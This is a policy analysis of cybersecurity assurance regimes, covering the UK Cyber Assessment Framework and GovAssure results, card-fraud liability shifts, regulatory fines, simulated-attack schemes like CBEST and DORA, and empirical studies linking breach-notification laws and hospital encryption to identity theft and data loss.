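| Not achieved (any one is enough) | Partially achieved (all needed) | Achieved (all needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore the policies or follow them only partially | Staff follow most policies, and the organisation monitors this | Staff follow all policies, and the organisation evaluates whether they work |
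| The organisation does not try to detect violations | It fully investigates violations that could harm the service and tracks the rest | It takes appropriate action on all violations that could harm the service, including minor ones that add up |
| Security policies are not integrated with other policies | They are integrated, including with personnel checks | They are integrated, including with personnel checks |
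| Staff do not know their responsibilities | All staff know their responsibilities | Good communication at every level keeps staff aware |

Suppose a department runs a system that pays a state benefit, and its policy is to close a person's account within one working day of their leaving. The policy doesn't show whether this happens, so an assessor picks 40 people who left in the past year and compares their leaving dates with the dates their accounts closed. Thirty-six accounts closed on time. The other four, which belonged to contractors not listed in the personnel system, stayed open for a month.

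If staff follow the department's other policies about as well, the assessor could say that they follow "most" policies, which supports a partial grade, or that they follow them "only partially", which supports a fail. The case for a partial grade is good if the department's own monthly check had already found the four accounts and staff had investigated whether anyone used them. If the assessor found the accounts first, the department was apparently not looking for violations, and that alone would normally mean "not achieved".

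The missing contractors are harder to excuse, because poor integration with personnel procedures is also a sign of failure. But NCSC lets assessors accept a different safeguard that meets the same objective, so an assessor might decide that the monthly check compensates. To earn "achieved", the department would have to close every account on time and show that the policy works, perhaps with records confirming that nobody had used a former colleague's account.

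An assessor with a checklist could have ticked "leavers' policy exists" in a minute. The reader learns much more about the department's security from the CAF grade, but assessors need longer to reach it, and two competent assessors might disagree about it.

### Profiles and target grades

Few organisations need to achieve all 41 outcomes. A profile sets the target for each outcome as "achieved", "partially achieved" or, where the capability would be excessive, "not applicable". NCSC writes the framework but has no regulatory powers, so the body that oversees an organisation chooses its profile.

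That body can base the profile on the kind of attacker the organisation should withstand. A partial grade on supply chain security, for example, requires suppliers to show that they can cope with "common threats". The full grade requires critical suppliers to be able to cope with capable, well-resourced attackers, such as foreign intelligence services. A profile aimed at ordinary criminals could set the partial grade as its target.

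GovAssure, the scheme that applies the CAF to government systems, has two profiles. According to *Introduction to the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF)*, a guide for departments, officials used ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to model likely and damaging attacks on government organisations, then chose the indicators that would counter them. Like CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, the profiles direct effort towards what attackers actually do. But only signed-in users can see the profiles, so outside researchers cannot easily check the choices.

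Profiles allow an organisation to meet its target without fully achieving every outcome. NHS Digital guidance sets "partially achieved" as the expected grade for an outcome that includes ensuring no single vulnerability can disrupt an essential service.

### Why NCSC rejects checklists, and what that costs

One of NCSC's design requirements for the CAF was to discourage "tick-box exercises". NCSC argues that the right way to reach an outcome varies with an organisation's circumstances, so no list of indicators can be complete or apply word for word everywhere. Some of the CAF's signs of failure describe box-ticking directly, such as a project whose security depends solely on completing a risk assessment, whatever the assessment finds, or a risk register that rates almost everything "medium".

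Assessing outcomes requires assessors who understand both security and the service they are assessing. Almost anyone can confirm that a board discussed security in March, but an assessor has to know the payment system well to judge whether the directors understand what an attack would do to benefit payments. Checking the basic controls in Cyber Essentials takes less expertise but covers far less.

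People with that expertise are scarce. In 2023–24 one in three cybersecurity roles in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff, according to *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Several departments had vacancies in more than half of their security roles, and 70% of the specialist security architects in post were temporary. Departments need such people to fix their systems as well as assess them.

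### GovAssure's first results

Before GovAssure, departments graded themselves against a set of minimum measures. The Government Security Group, the Cabinet Office unit then in charge, used those answers to estimate that 25% of government organisations met the minimum in 2022. The National Audit Office calls the data limited and subjective. GovAssure, which began in April 2023, kept the self-assessment but added an independent reviewer. The sample *GovAssure Independent Assurance Review Report (IARR)* (2026) shows the department's verdict beside the reviewer's, so a reader can see where the department overrated itself.

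The process can require a lot of writing. GovAssure has been using an older version of the CAF with 39 outcomes. Twelve mostly concern the whole organisation, so a department can usually reuse those answers, but it must answer the other 27 separately for each system. At UK Government Security's limit of 1,500 words per outcome, a department with three systems could write 93 summaries (12 + 3 × 27) totalling 139,500 words. Few summaries are likely to reach the limit, but the scheme is still clearly open to the complaint that compliance takes time away from security work.

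In the first round, which ran until July 2024, 35 departments and other public bodies assessed 72 systems they considered critical. Independent reviewers checked 58 of them and found significant gaps. Several basic capabilities were weak across departments, including tracking equipment, monitoring systems for attacks and planning how to respond. The Government Security Group told ministers that the risk was extremely high.

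The true position was probably worse, because GovAssure left out legacy systems, which are outdated but still in use. Departments reported at least 228 of these in March 2024 and rated 63 as having both a high likelihood and a high impact of failure or attack. They had no fully funded plan to deal with 120 of the 228.

The Government Security Group excluded legacy systems because many of its recommended controls would not apply to them. That reason is odd under a framework built around capabilities, because the CAF allows assessors to give credit for other protective measures, such as isolating an old system that no longer receives patches from the rest of the network. The exclusion suggests that officials treated the indicators partly as a list of controls.

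Less has been published about later rounds. In January 2026 a minister told Parliament that GovAssure was entering its third year and offered "an unprecedented picture of current resilience levels", according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 6th January 2026* (2026). The sample report shows that the 2025–26 round still used version 3.2 of the CAF, although NCSC had published version 4.0 in August 2025, so reviewers were not yet grading version 4.0's new outcomes on understanding attackers and secure software development.

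### Whether departments fixed what reviewers found

The Government Security Group had agreed a targeted improvement plan with each reviewed department by August 2024, but by November it had not asked for any progress reports. The National Audit Office also found that the group lacked good enough measures to show whether its work was effective.

Departments had known about many of their problems but had not fixed them. They received £1.3 billion for cybersecurity and legacy systems in the 2021 spending review, but from January 2023 some cut their security programmes sharply to pay for other priorities. The British Library was still rebuilding its systems a year after a ransomware attack in October 2023, which the National Audit Office says was more severe because of underinvestment in technology and security.

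Finding gaps therefore does not ensure that they are fixed. The US Office of Personnel Management had the same problem, receiving adverse findings for seven years before its breach. But the GovAssure results did change policy. Ministers had aimed to make government "significantly hardened" against attack by 2025 and the whole public sector resilient to known attack methods by 2030. In January 2026 DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) called the risk "critically high", cited GovAssure's findings and conceded that the public sector would miss the 2030 target.

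The plan relies less on each department protecting itself. A new Government Cyber Unit in DSIT sets requirements, offers shared services and tackles severe risks that no department can handle alone. DSIT's most senior civil servant is now responsible for risks that span government, while the leaders of each public body remain accountable for their own systems. Departments also answer for the sectors they oversee, as the health department does for NHS trusts.

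These changes address much of what the National Audit Office criticised, including confusion about who was responsible for what. The plan's central funding is less convincing, at just over £210 million, or about a sixth of what departments received in 2021. Nearly half of the government's £4.7 billion IT spending in 2019 went on departments' legacy systems. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, saw more urgency but doubted that the measures and funding could make a difference, according to RUSI's *Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026).

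The plan's first phase runs until March 2027, so it is too early to judge its results, and officials are not yet reporting a recovery. In *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, Martin (2026) reported in November that Michael Brunton-Spall of the Government Cyber Unit had told a House of Lords committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience".

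### Essential services and the new law

Outside government, the CAF matters mainly because of the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018. They require operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and some digital service providers, to take security measures. Twelve regulators enforce them, according to the trade association techUK, and each can decide whether to use the CAF and which grades to expect. In June 2026, for example, the government's consultation *Large Load Controllers* opened on a CAF profile for companies that remotely manage the electricity use of smart appliances.

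The government reviewed the regulations in 2020 and 2022 and concluded that they were having a positive effect, but too slowly. The 2022 review found that more than half of essential-service operators had updated or strengthened their policies and processes since 2018. This is weak evidence of better security, since a company can update a policy without its staff following it.

The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's case for new rules, later found in its opinion *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025) that DSIT had provided evidence of the problem it wanted new legislation to solve, including large gaps in the regulations' coverage. This finding supports the argument for covering more companies, but doesn't show that the companies already covered suffered fewer incidents.

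The bill would extend the regulations to data centres, large load controllers, critical suppliers and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. Regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both the regulator and the NCSC would receive the reports. The duty would also cover intrusions that had not yet disrupted a service.

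The government also planned to formalise basic and enhanced CAF profiles, according to Cyber Exchange's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. A written statement published by the UK Parliament says ministers could update security requirements through secondary legislation, which is quicker than passing a new act. This approach also creates uncertainty. techUK's *Briefing on the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) criticises the bill for leaving "substantial detail" to later rules and guidance, which will largely determine whether it works.

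The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Commons sent it to the Lords in June (MLex, *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework*, 2026). While it was there, the government proposed powers over suppliers linked to hostile states, including a possible ban on buying from them (Woollacott, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, 2026). In October, it also tabled an amendment on learning from AI-related security incidents (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

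In October the Lords defeated the government twice, voting for a register of foreign powers that pose cyber threats and for regular reviews of whether the legislation was working. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December.

Even then, most of the public sector will fall outside the law. DSIT promises to hold government to "equivalent standards" through its action plan, but a department that misses one of the plan's targets has not broken the law. The Lords committee that heard from Brunton-Spall called the bill's scope limited and urged ministers to widen it.

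### Whether the indicators become a checklist

NCSC's warnings do not stop assessors from using the indicators as a checklist, and the grading rule encourages it because an organisation normally needs every statement in one column and none in another. The list is also growing, with 108 indicators added in version 4.0, according to *Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) v4.0 Explained* (Hudson, 2025). NCSC gives each indicator a reference number, much as a catalogue of controls would. GovAssure's guide says the indicators are not a "tick-list", but it also tells departments to supply statements and evidence showing how they meet the indicators.

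Pressure to use the indicators this way will probably increase if the profiles become part of the law. A company facing a penalty will want to know exactly how many days "promptly" allows, and a regulator that expects an appeal will want an answer it can defend.

Still, a checklist made from these indicators would be better than many. A department can buy a risk assessment from a contractor, but evidence that staff follow its policies is harder to buy. The indicators do the most harm when assessors accept a well-written summary as proof. A simulated attack, like those some banks undergo, would test more directly whether an organisation can detect and stop an intruder.

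The government could measure how much assessors rely on the indicators by counting how often their grades differ from the ones they would get by applying the indicators mechanically. If the grades almost never differ, the assessors are in effect using a checklist.

But more judgement would make the grades less consistent. Suppose two reviewers agree on each outcome 95% of the time. If their disagreements are independent, they will differ on an average of about two of 39 outcomes and produce identical results for only 14% of systems (0.95³⁹). US inspectors general had a similar problem when they applied vague FISMA guidance differently. GovAssure could measure the disagreement by having two reviewers grade some systems without seeing each other's results.

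### Grades and incidents

No public evidence shows that organisations with better CAF grades suffer fewer or less damaging incidents. The case for the CAF rests on its logic and on the attack modelling behind the government profiles. An organisation that knows what equipment it has and watches for intruders will probably do better than one that does neither, but nobody has measured the difference.

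GovAssure's first round was too small to show whether systems with better grades have fewer serious incidents. Suppose a system with poor grades has a 20% chance of a serious incident each year and one with good grades has a 10% chance. By the standard sample-size formula, a researcher would need to follow about 196 systems of each kind for a year to detect the difference. If the 58 reviewed systems were split evenly between good and poor grades, that would take nearly seven years. Some departments have also been reluctant to tell the rest of government about their incidents.

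The new law could allow a better study, because regulators would receive more incident reports and many regulators already hold CAF assessments of the same companies. As with the card industry's standard, a fair test would compare companies that had incidents with similar companies that did not.

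## Making failure costly or visible: liability, penalties and simulated attacks

GovAssure's reviewers can tell a department that its defences are weak but cannot make it repair them, and CISA similarly struggles to make agencies comply when they miss its deadlines. Other regimes put more pressure on organisations by making them pay for failures or by staging attacks that expose their weaknesses. One of the clearest examples is a rule on counterfeit cards that the card networks applied alongside PCI DSS.

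### Moving the loss to shops without chip terminals

A magnetic stripe gives the till the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip generates a new code for each payment, which makes a copied code useless. This works only if the bank issues a chip card and the shop installs a terminal that reads it. In 2015, 2% of US in-person card payments used a chip, compared with 97% in Europe, according to the Federal Reserve.

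The US card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that they would change who paid for counterfeit fraud, starting on 1 October 2015. The table sets out the rule as described by the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank.

| | Shop has no chip terminal | Shop has a chip terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Card has no chip | Bank pays | Bank pays |
| Card has a chip | Shop pays | Bank pays |

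A bank that issued chip cards could therefore pass the loss to any shop without a chip terminal. The shop could pass it back by installing one, which also made the fraud much harder to commit. By 2022, nearly 90% of in-person payments with credit cards and ordinary debit cards used both a chip card and a chip terminal.

Nobody had to inspect the shops. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains that merchants paid through chargebacks, which reverse a payment the shop has already received. The payment record can show whether the card had a chip and how the terminal read it. By contrast, a stolen card number might have leaked from any of several companies, and finding out which can take a forensic investigation.

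Shops could choose when to upgrade to chip terminals, or accept the losses instead. On the largest debit networks, counterfeit fraud in 2015 came to about $9 for every $10,000 of in-person spending. At that rate, a café with $200,000 of card sales would lose $180 a year and might reasonably wait, while a shop with $5 million would lose $4,500. Only a working chip terminal moved the loss back to the bank, so a shop that checked customers' identity documents instead might have had less fraud but still paid for any that got through.

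### What happened to card fraud

Counterfeit card fraud fell from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Visa (2019) reported larger falls between September 2015 and March 2019, of 87% at merchants that had finished upgrading and 62% at all US merchants. The 62% figure is the better guide to the rule's effect, because counterfeiters blocked at one shop could try another that still relied on the stripe.

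Later figures for debit cards are less encouraging. The Kansas City Fed estimates that counterfeit fraud fell from 3.2 basis points (hundredths of 1%) of in-person spending in 2015 to 1.7 in 2021 on networks that traditionally require a PIN. On the other networks, which include Visa and Mastercard, it fell from 9.0 to 6.6 by 2017 but was back at 9.1 in 2021. This may be partly because criminals make counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips, so that the terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead.

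The chip also doesn't verify that the person holding the card owns it. Many countries required a PIN as well, but the large US networks relied on signatures and stopped requiring even those in 2018. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on those networks nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021.

Thieves could also use stolen card numbers online, where no terminal reads the chip. Cordray (2016), in *Why US Card Fraud Is Now Present and Accounted For*, expected fraud to move online because it had already done so in other developed countries. Fraud in remote purchases, which are mostly online, rose from about $3.4 billion in 2015 to $4.6 billion in 2016. That increase was three times the drop in counterfeit fraud. The chip rule can't explain all of it, because remote fraud was already growing, according to CUInsight's *The Fed's fraud study reveals the expected and unexpected*.

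Shifting fraud losses improves security only if they fall on someone who can prevent them. Cardholders can report a missing card promptly, but they can't upgrade a shop's terminal. By 2021 they bore 2.5 basis points of in-person debit fraud on the large networks, more than before, although neither the law nor the networks' consumer protection rules had changed.

### Fines for electricity companies

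Most security failures leave no payment record that ties the loss to one company, so regulators often rely on penalties. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), supervised by a federal regulator, enforces security standards for the power grid, known as CIP. The maximum fine is more than $1 million per violation per day, and NERC can fine a company even if no attack has occurred. In 2019 it fined a company $10 million for 127 violations, an average of about $79,000 per violation. NERC withheld the company's name, but reporters identified it as Duke Energy.

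Suppose a company can spend $1 million a year on working controls or $200,000 on documents that look just as good to an auditor. Faking compliance saves it $800,000 a year. If it has ten missing controls and auditors find them all, fines at the 2019 average would come to $790,000, slightly less than one year's saving. Fines nearer the legal maximum would exceed that saving, but they would deter faking only if auditors could tell working controls from good documents.

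Fines also give companies a reason to narrow what the rules cover. Early versions of CIP let companies decide which of their assets were critical. In 2009 NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, reported that only 31% of companies answering a survey had identified at least one critical asset. Some of the others may have owned nothing critical, but among power plant owners and operators only 29% had identified one. NERC later replaced this discretion with fixed criteria.

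Since 2020 the regulators have kept CIP penalty notices confidential to avoid helping attackers. A fined company therefore loses money but faces little pressure from customers or investors, who usually don't know about the fine.

### Lawsuits over false claims

US government contractors that misstate their security risk being sued under the False Claims Act. The government can recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A whistleblower who brings a successful case usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Unlike a breach victim suing an assessor, the government can sue even if no breach has occurred.

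In January 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of 110 for meeting NIST's security requirements, according to the Justice Department. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, on a scale that runs down to −203. MORSECORP corrected the score 11 months later, three months after the government subpoenaed the company. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which a whistleblower received $851,000.

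If the company in the example expected a settlement of that size, faking compliance for a year would still save it money on average unless the chance of getting caught exceeded 17% ($800,000 ÷ $4.6 million). Occasional audits might not make detection that likely, but it becomes much more likely when an employee knows the score is false and could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars by reporting it.

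The False Claims Act penalises contractors that misrepresent their security practices. A contractor that honestly reports a poor score is not liable under the Act for that score, though it may lose work. The threat of a lawsuit should therefore make scores more truthful, but the government still has to refuse contracts to companies whose scores are too low.

### A legal defence for companies that comply

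Some US states reward compliance instead. Since 2018, Ohio law has given businesses that suffer a data breach a defence against certain lawsuits if they had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. NIST's framework qualifies, and so does PCI DSS if the business also follows another recognised framework. The business must prove that it both wrote and followed its programme. Connecticut passed a weaker version in 2021, which protects compliant businesses only from punitive damages.

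The effect depends on how closely courts examine the business's security. Suppose the company in the example has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, working controls would halve that chance, and a breach would result in $20 million in damages. Its expected damages are $400,000 a year without the controls and $200,000 with them.

If courts accept good documents as proof, the company can spend $200,000 on documents and avoid the full $400,000 in damages. Working controls would then save it nothing more, so the law would weaken its reason to buy them. If courts require evidence that the controls worked in practice, documents alone would save it nothing, and working controls would save $400,000 instead of $200,000. Few published decisions show which approach courts will take.

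### How CBEST attacks a bank

A simulated attack can expose a weakness that good documents hide. UK financial regulators have run such tests on important banks, insurers and other financial firms since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST. According to the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the process takes 9 to 12 months on average.

The regulator identifies the services to test, such as payments, and a small control group inside the firm proposes the systems behind them. The firm then hires a threat intelligence company and a team of penetration testers, both of which need the Bank's accreditation. The intelligence company works out who is likely to attack the firm, how those attackers operate and what they could learn about it from outside. The testers then attack the firm's live systems, using scenarios based on this research, typically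 over about 14 weeks. Only the control group knows about the test, so security staff respond as they would to a real intruder.

Suppose the intelligence company finds job advertisements that name a bank's payment software, and knows of a gang that phones helpdesks pretending to be staff. The testers might persuade the helpdesk to reset a password, then use that account to try to reach the payment system and gain the power to approve a payment, without sending one. If they get stuck, the control group can help them to the next stage so that the test also covers defences further inside the network.

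The regulator receives the reports after the firm removes personal and technical details that an attacker could use. CBEST has no pass mark. The firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator tracks its progress, often for six to twelve months.

The firm chooses and pays the testers, so they have the same conflict of interest as other auditors. The regulator reduces it by reviewing the scenarios and following the attack as it happens. Testers must also report a firm that warns its security staff about the test, leaves out weak systems or presses for a favourable result. A successful break-in is hard for the firm to dispute, but a failed one may mean either that the defences were good or that the testers were unskilled or lenient.

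### Compulsory tests in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo similar tests at least every three years. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how the tests work for the eurozone's most significant banks, for which the ECB is the responsible authority.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules. An outside company must supply the threat intelligence. The firm selects at least three scenarios, only one of which may involve a hypothetical future threat. The attack must last at least 12 weeks. A firm can use its own employees as attackers but must hire outsiders for every third test. Afterwards the attackers and defenders replay the attack together, and the firm submits a repair plan that identifies the root cause of each weakness.

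The authority then issues an attestation that the firm carried out the test as the rules require. A firm can receive one even if the testers reached every target, so customers cannot use it to judge how well the firm defended itself.

### What the tests found and who learned about it

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests without naming the firms. The testers often succeeded by exploiting basic weaknesses, including unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords staff had saved in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did not check who was calling. Some firms had poorly tuned monitoring that missed the early stages of an attack. Many of these firms probably had written policies against such practices.

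The summary does not say how many firms had each weakness, and 13 firms would be too few for precise estimates anyway. If four of 13 randomly sampled firms shared a weakness, the true share among similar firms could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 61%. These firms are not a random sample, because regulators select most of them.

Cost is one reason for the small numbers. SureCloud's *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, prices a DORA test at £200,000 or more, compared with £10,000 to £50,000 for most ordinary penetration tests. A large bank can afford that, but most of the businesses that PCI DSS covers can't. In 2024 UK regulators introduced a related scheme, STAR-FS, to extend this kind of testing to more financial firms.

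Outsiders see very little of the results of CBEST tests. Before 2023 the regulators shared the findings only with participating firms, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). Publishing a bank's weaknesses would help attackers, but secrecy prevents customers from avoiding a badly defended bank and researchers from checking whether banks that did well in the tests later suffered fewer breaches.

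Scrutiny may change a bank's behaviour even when the results stay private. *Disciplining digital risk* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, studied 109 large eurozone banks before and after the ECB announced a 2024 exercise on how they would respond to and recover from a cyberattack. The exercise did not attack live systems or directly affect banks' capital requirements, and the ECB did not publish results for individual banks. Security spending nevertheless rose by about 45% across the sector. Banks that had been spending less than their risks seemed to justify increased it by about 80% relative to the others.

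The 45% is weak evidence that the exercise had an effect, because the EU had adopted DORA in December 2022 and banks were also preparing for that. The comparison between banks is stronger evidence, since DORA applied to all of them. Low spenders might have caught up anyway, but those that received little attention from supervisors hardly changed, which suggests that the scrutiny mattered. The study measured spending, so it cannot show whether the banks became harder to break into.

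## What studies of breaches and insurance claims found

Higher security spending does not guarantee fewer breaches, so some researchers have tried to link rules, certificates and controls directly to rates of identity theft, breaches or insurance claims. The main difficulty is selection, because organisations that choose to certify or buy security software differ in other ways from those that don't, and those differences may explain their better record.

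Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making an insurance claim each year and careless firms a 5% chance, and a certificate changes neither. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, certified firms claim at a rate of 1.4% and the others at 4.2%. Comparing the two groups would make the certificate appear to prevent two-thirds of claims, although it prevents none. Such comparisons can also hide a real benefit, because firms that attract more attacks buy more protection.

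The best studies therefore use a change that organisations did not choose, such as a new law.

### Breach-notification laws and identity theft

In 2003 California began requiring firms to tell people when their personal information was lost or stolen, and by the end of 2009, 45 US states had such laws. The laws do not prescribe security controls. Supporters expected people who were notified to protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit reports, and expected firms to guard data better to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices.

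States adopted breach notification laws at different times, so states with a law can be compared with states that had none. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) illustrates this with Colorado, which adopted a law in 2006, and New Mexico, which had none. Between 2006 and 2007, identity theft reports per 100,000 people fell from 92.5 to 89 in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, the law prevented eight reports per 100,000 people (3.5 + 4.5).

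Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, extended this comparison to all 50 states over 16 half-year periods from 2002 to 2009, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. In simplified form, their equation is:

log(identity theft reports) = β × law + state effect + period effect + other factors

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Arizona's higher rate than North Dakota's. The period effect removes changes that affected the whole country, such as the jump in reports in 2008. The other factors include income, unemployment and reports of other kinds of fraud. After these adjustments, β is the average change in a state that adopts a law, compared with states whose legal position did not change at that time.

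Romanosky and colleagues' manuscript estimates the reduction in identity theft at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The published journal version gives 6.1%. The estimate depends on the data and the model. A 2008 draft found no statistically significant effect, according to Shostack + Friends' *Please read more carefully* (2008). When the researchers used the rate of identity theft instead of its logarithm, the reduction was about 4% and only marginally significant. Stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than weaker ones.

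The 5.7% estimate covers identity theft of every kind, although the manuscript describes it as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches. If breaches caused 30% of all identity theft, and the laws reduced only that part, theft caused by breaches must have fallen by about 19%. People's own precautions seem unlikely to explain such a large fall. In one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. So either firms improved their security considerably or the estimate is too high.

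However, the comparison could understate the laws' total effect. The laws protect a state's residents wherever the firm is based, so a national retailer had to notify its Californian customers of breaches from 2003. If the retailer improved security across the company, people in states without a law benefited too, and the difference between states shrank.

### Later studies disagree

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, examined 2005 to 2019 and found no decrease in the number of breaches or of records exposed. They found a decrease in identity theft up to 2010, but not over the full period.

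Their method and the one in the 2011 study can go wrong when a law's effect grows over time, because both partly compare late adopters with early ones. Suppose a law lowers identity theft reports by four per 100,000 people in its first year and by another four in its second. When a late state adopts the law, its reports fall by four that year, but so do those of a state that adopted it a year earlier, so comparing the two suggests that the law did nothing.

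Kesari avoided this by comparing each state that adopted the law with an average of states without it, weighted to match the adopting state's earlier record of identity theft. The study used data up to 2020 and estimated the effects of individual provisions.

| What the law requires or allows | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Notify the people affected | Down 5.6% |
| Also notify a state regulator | Down 9.6% |
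| Also notify credit reporting agencies | Down 7.7% |
| Notify within a fixed time | Down 9.3% |
| Victims can sue | Down 3.4% |
| Notify if encrypted data is stolen with its key | Down 11.5% |
| Notify even if the firm judges the risk to be low | Up 4.9% |

Kesari's summary gives no margins of error, so some of the differences between provisions may be due to chance. The result for time limits is especially doubtful because the adopting states matched their comparison groups much less closely before the law than they did for the other provisions. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, with data up to 2015, found the opposite for time limits, encryption and low-risk breaches. Both studies found that notifying regulators and credit agencies, and letting victims sue, were associated with less identity theft.

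Romanosky and colleagues avoided breach counts because the laws themselves make more breaches public. Vaaler and Greenwood used a non-profit organisation's list of breaches, so better reporting may have hidden a real fall in breaches.

*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* nevertheless reports a significant fall in breaches after states adopted the laws. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Extra reporting should raise the number of recorded breaches, so it could explain a finding of no change more easily than a fall. But the two studies made similar comparisons and got different answers, so the effect on breaches remains unsettled.

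If the laws do work, it may not be because companies fear losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, examined sales at 302 stores of a US retailer over the 20 weeks around its disclosure of a large breach and found no evidence that sales fell. A study of one retailer is not enough to settle the question. A breach can also be expensive even if every customer stays, and Target recorded $248 million in costs from its breach.

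### Encryption and lost patient records

Many notification laws exempt encrypted data, which nobody can read without a key. Miller and Tucker (2011) used these exemptions in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* to test whether encryption prevents data loss. They followed 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008, combining a survey of each hospital's software with a volunteer-compiled list of publicised breaches. In an average year, 1.9% of hospitals had a publicised breach. Hospitals with encryption were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one than hospitals of similar size, finances and technology without it.

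This could be selection, since a hospital with more valuable records has more reason to encrypt them and more to lose. Miller and Tucker therefore used the legal exemption as an instrumental variable, since it should affect breaches only through encryption. The share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% before the law to 52% after it where the law exempted all encrypted data, and from 50% to 54% where it did not. From this extra adoption, Miller and Tucker estimated that encryption raised the chance of a publicised breach by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9).

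Miller and Tucker suggest that staff take less care of a laptop they believe is safe, and that hospitals with encryption pay less attention to which employees can read the records. Encryption does not stop an insider who has the key, and it fails if the key is lost along with the data. In August 2006 a thief stole a laptop containing details of 28,400 patients from the car of a nurse at a Detroit hospital. The data was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

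The types of breach give these explanations some support. In the simpler comparison, hospitals with encryption had more cases of lost equipment and of fraud, but not of theft. In the instrumental-variable version, only the increase in fraud was statistically significant, and the whole sample contained only about 64 fraud cases.

Another explanation, more important for compliance, is that the second estimate reflects hospitals that adopted encryption because of the exemption. Miller and Tucker suggest that these hospitals may have applied it less thoroughly than those that wanted to protect patients. A blanket exemption rewards a hospital for encrypting its data even if it protects the key poorly. Kesari's largest estimated fall in identity theft came from laws that still require notification when a thief also takes the key.

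The study's main weakness is that it measures data loss rather than harm. A missing laptop counts the same whether or not anyone can read its data, so publicised losses could rise while fewer patients suffered fraud. The survey also asked only whether a hospital used encryption, not how much of its data it encrypted.

The instrument is reasonably convincing. The exemption did not increase adoption in states whose laws did not apply to hospitals, which suggests that hospitals elsewhere were responding to the exemption. But the sample included only eight breaches by hackers, so the results provide little evidence about the remote intrusions that now worry hospitals.

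### Buying security and using it

Researchers study US hospitals because industry surveys record which security products they have. The hospital studies that follow are weaker than Miller and Tucker's because they could not use a law to separate a product's effect from other differences between hospitals that buy it and those that don't.

*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) studied 243 hospitals using equations that let compliance and breaches affect each other. It found that at hospitals with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. The study measured compliance by the hospitals' own perception of it, and because breaches are rare, a sample of 243 could easily miss a modest benefit.

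A second study by the same researchers, *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), compared investments made before a breach with those made in response to one. It covered 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary*. The researchers used a Cox model to compare how long organisations went without a security failure. Proactive investment was associated with fewer failures, but the association was weaker where organisations were under external pressure to invest.

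Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary investment does more good than forced investment. An organisation that buys a product only to satisfy a regulator may well install it carelessly. But organisations that invest voluntarily are probably better run in general, so part of the benefit attributed to their investment probably comes from better management. Even if the conclusion is right, it is no reason to stop requiring negligent organisations to take security measures.

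Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) looked more directly at the difference between having security technology and using it. They called a hospital a "symbolic" adopter if it acquired a safeguard mainly for show and a "substantive" one if it built the safeguard into its daily work. The study covered nearly every US hospital from 2005 to 2013, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Greater IT Security Does Not Equal Fewer Cyberattacks for Hospitals, Study Shows*. Having more security systems did not by itself reduce breaches. Substantive adopters benefited, but only after some time.

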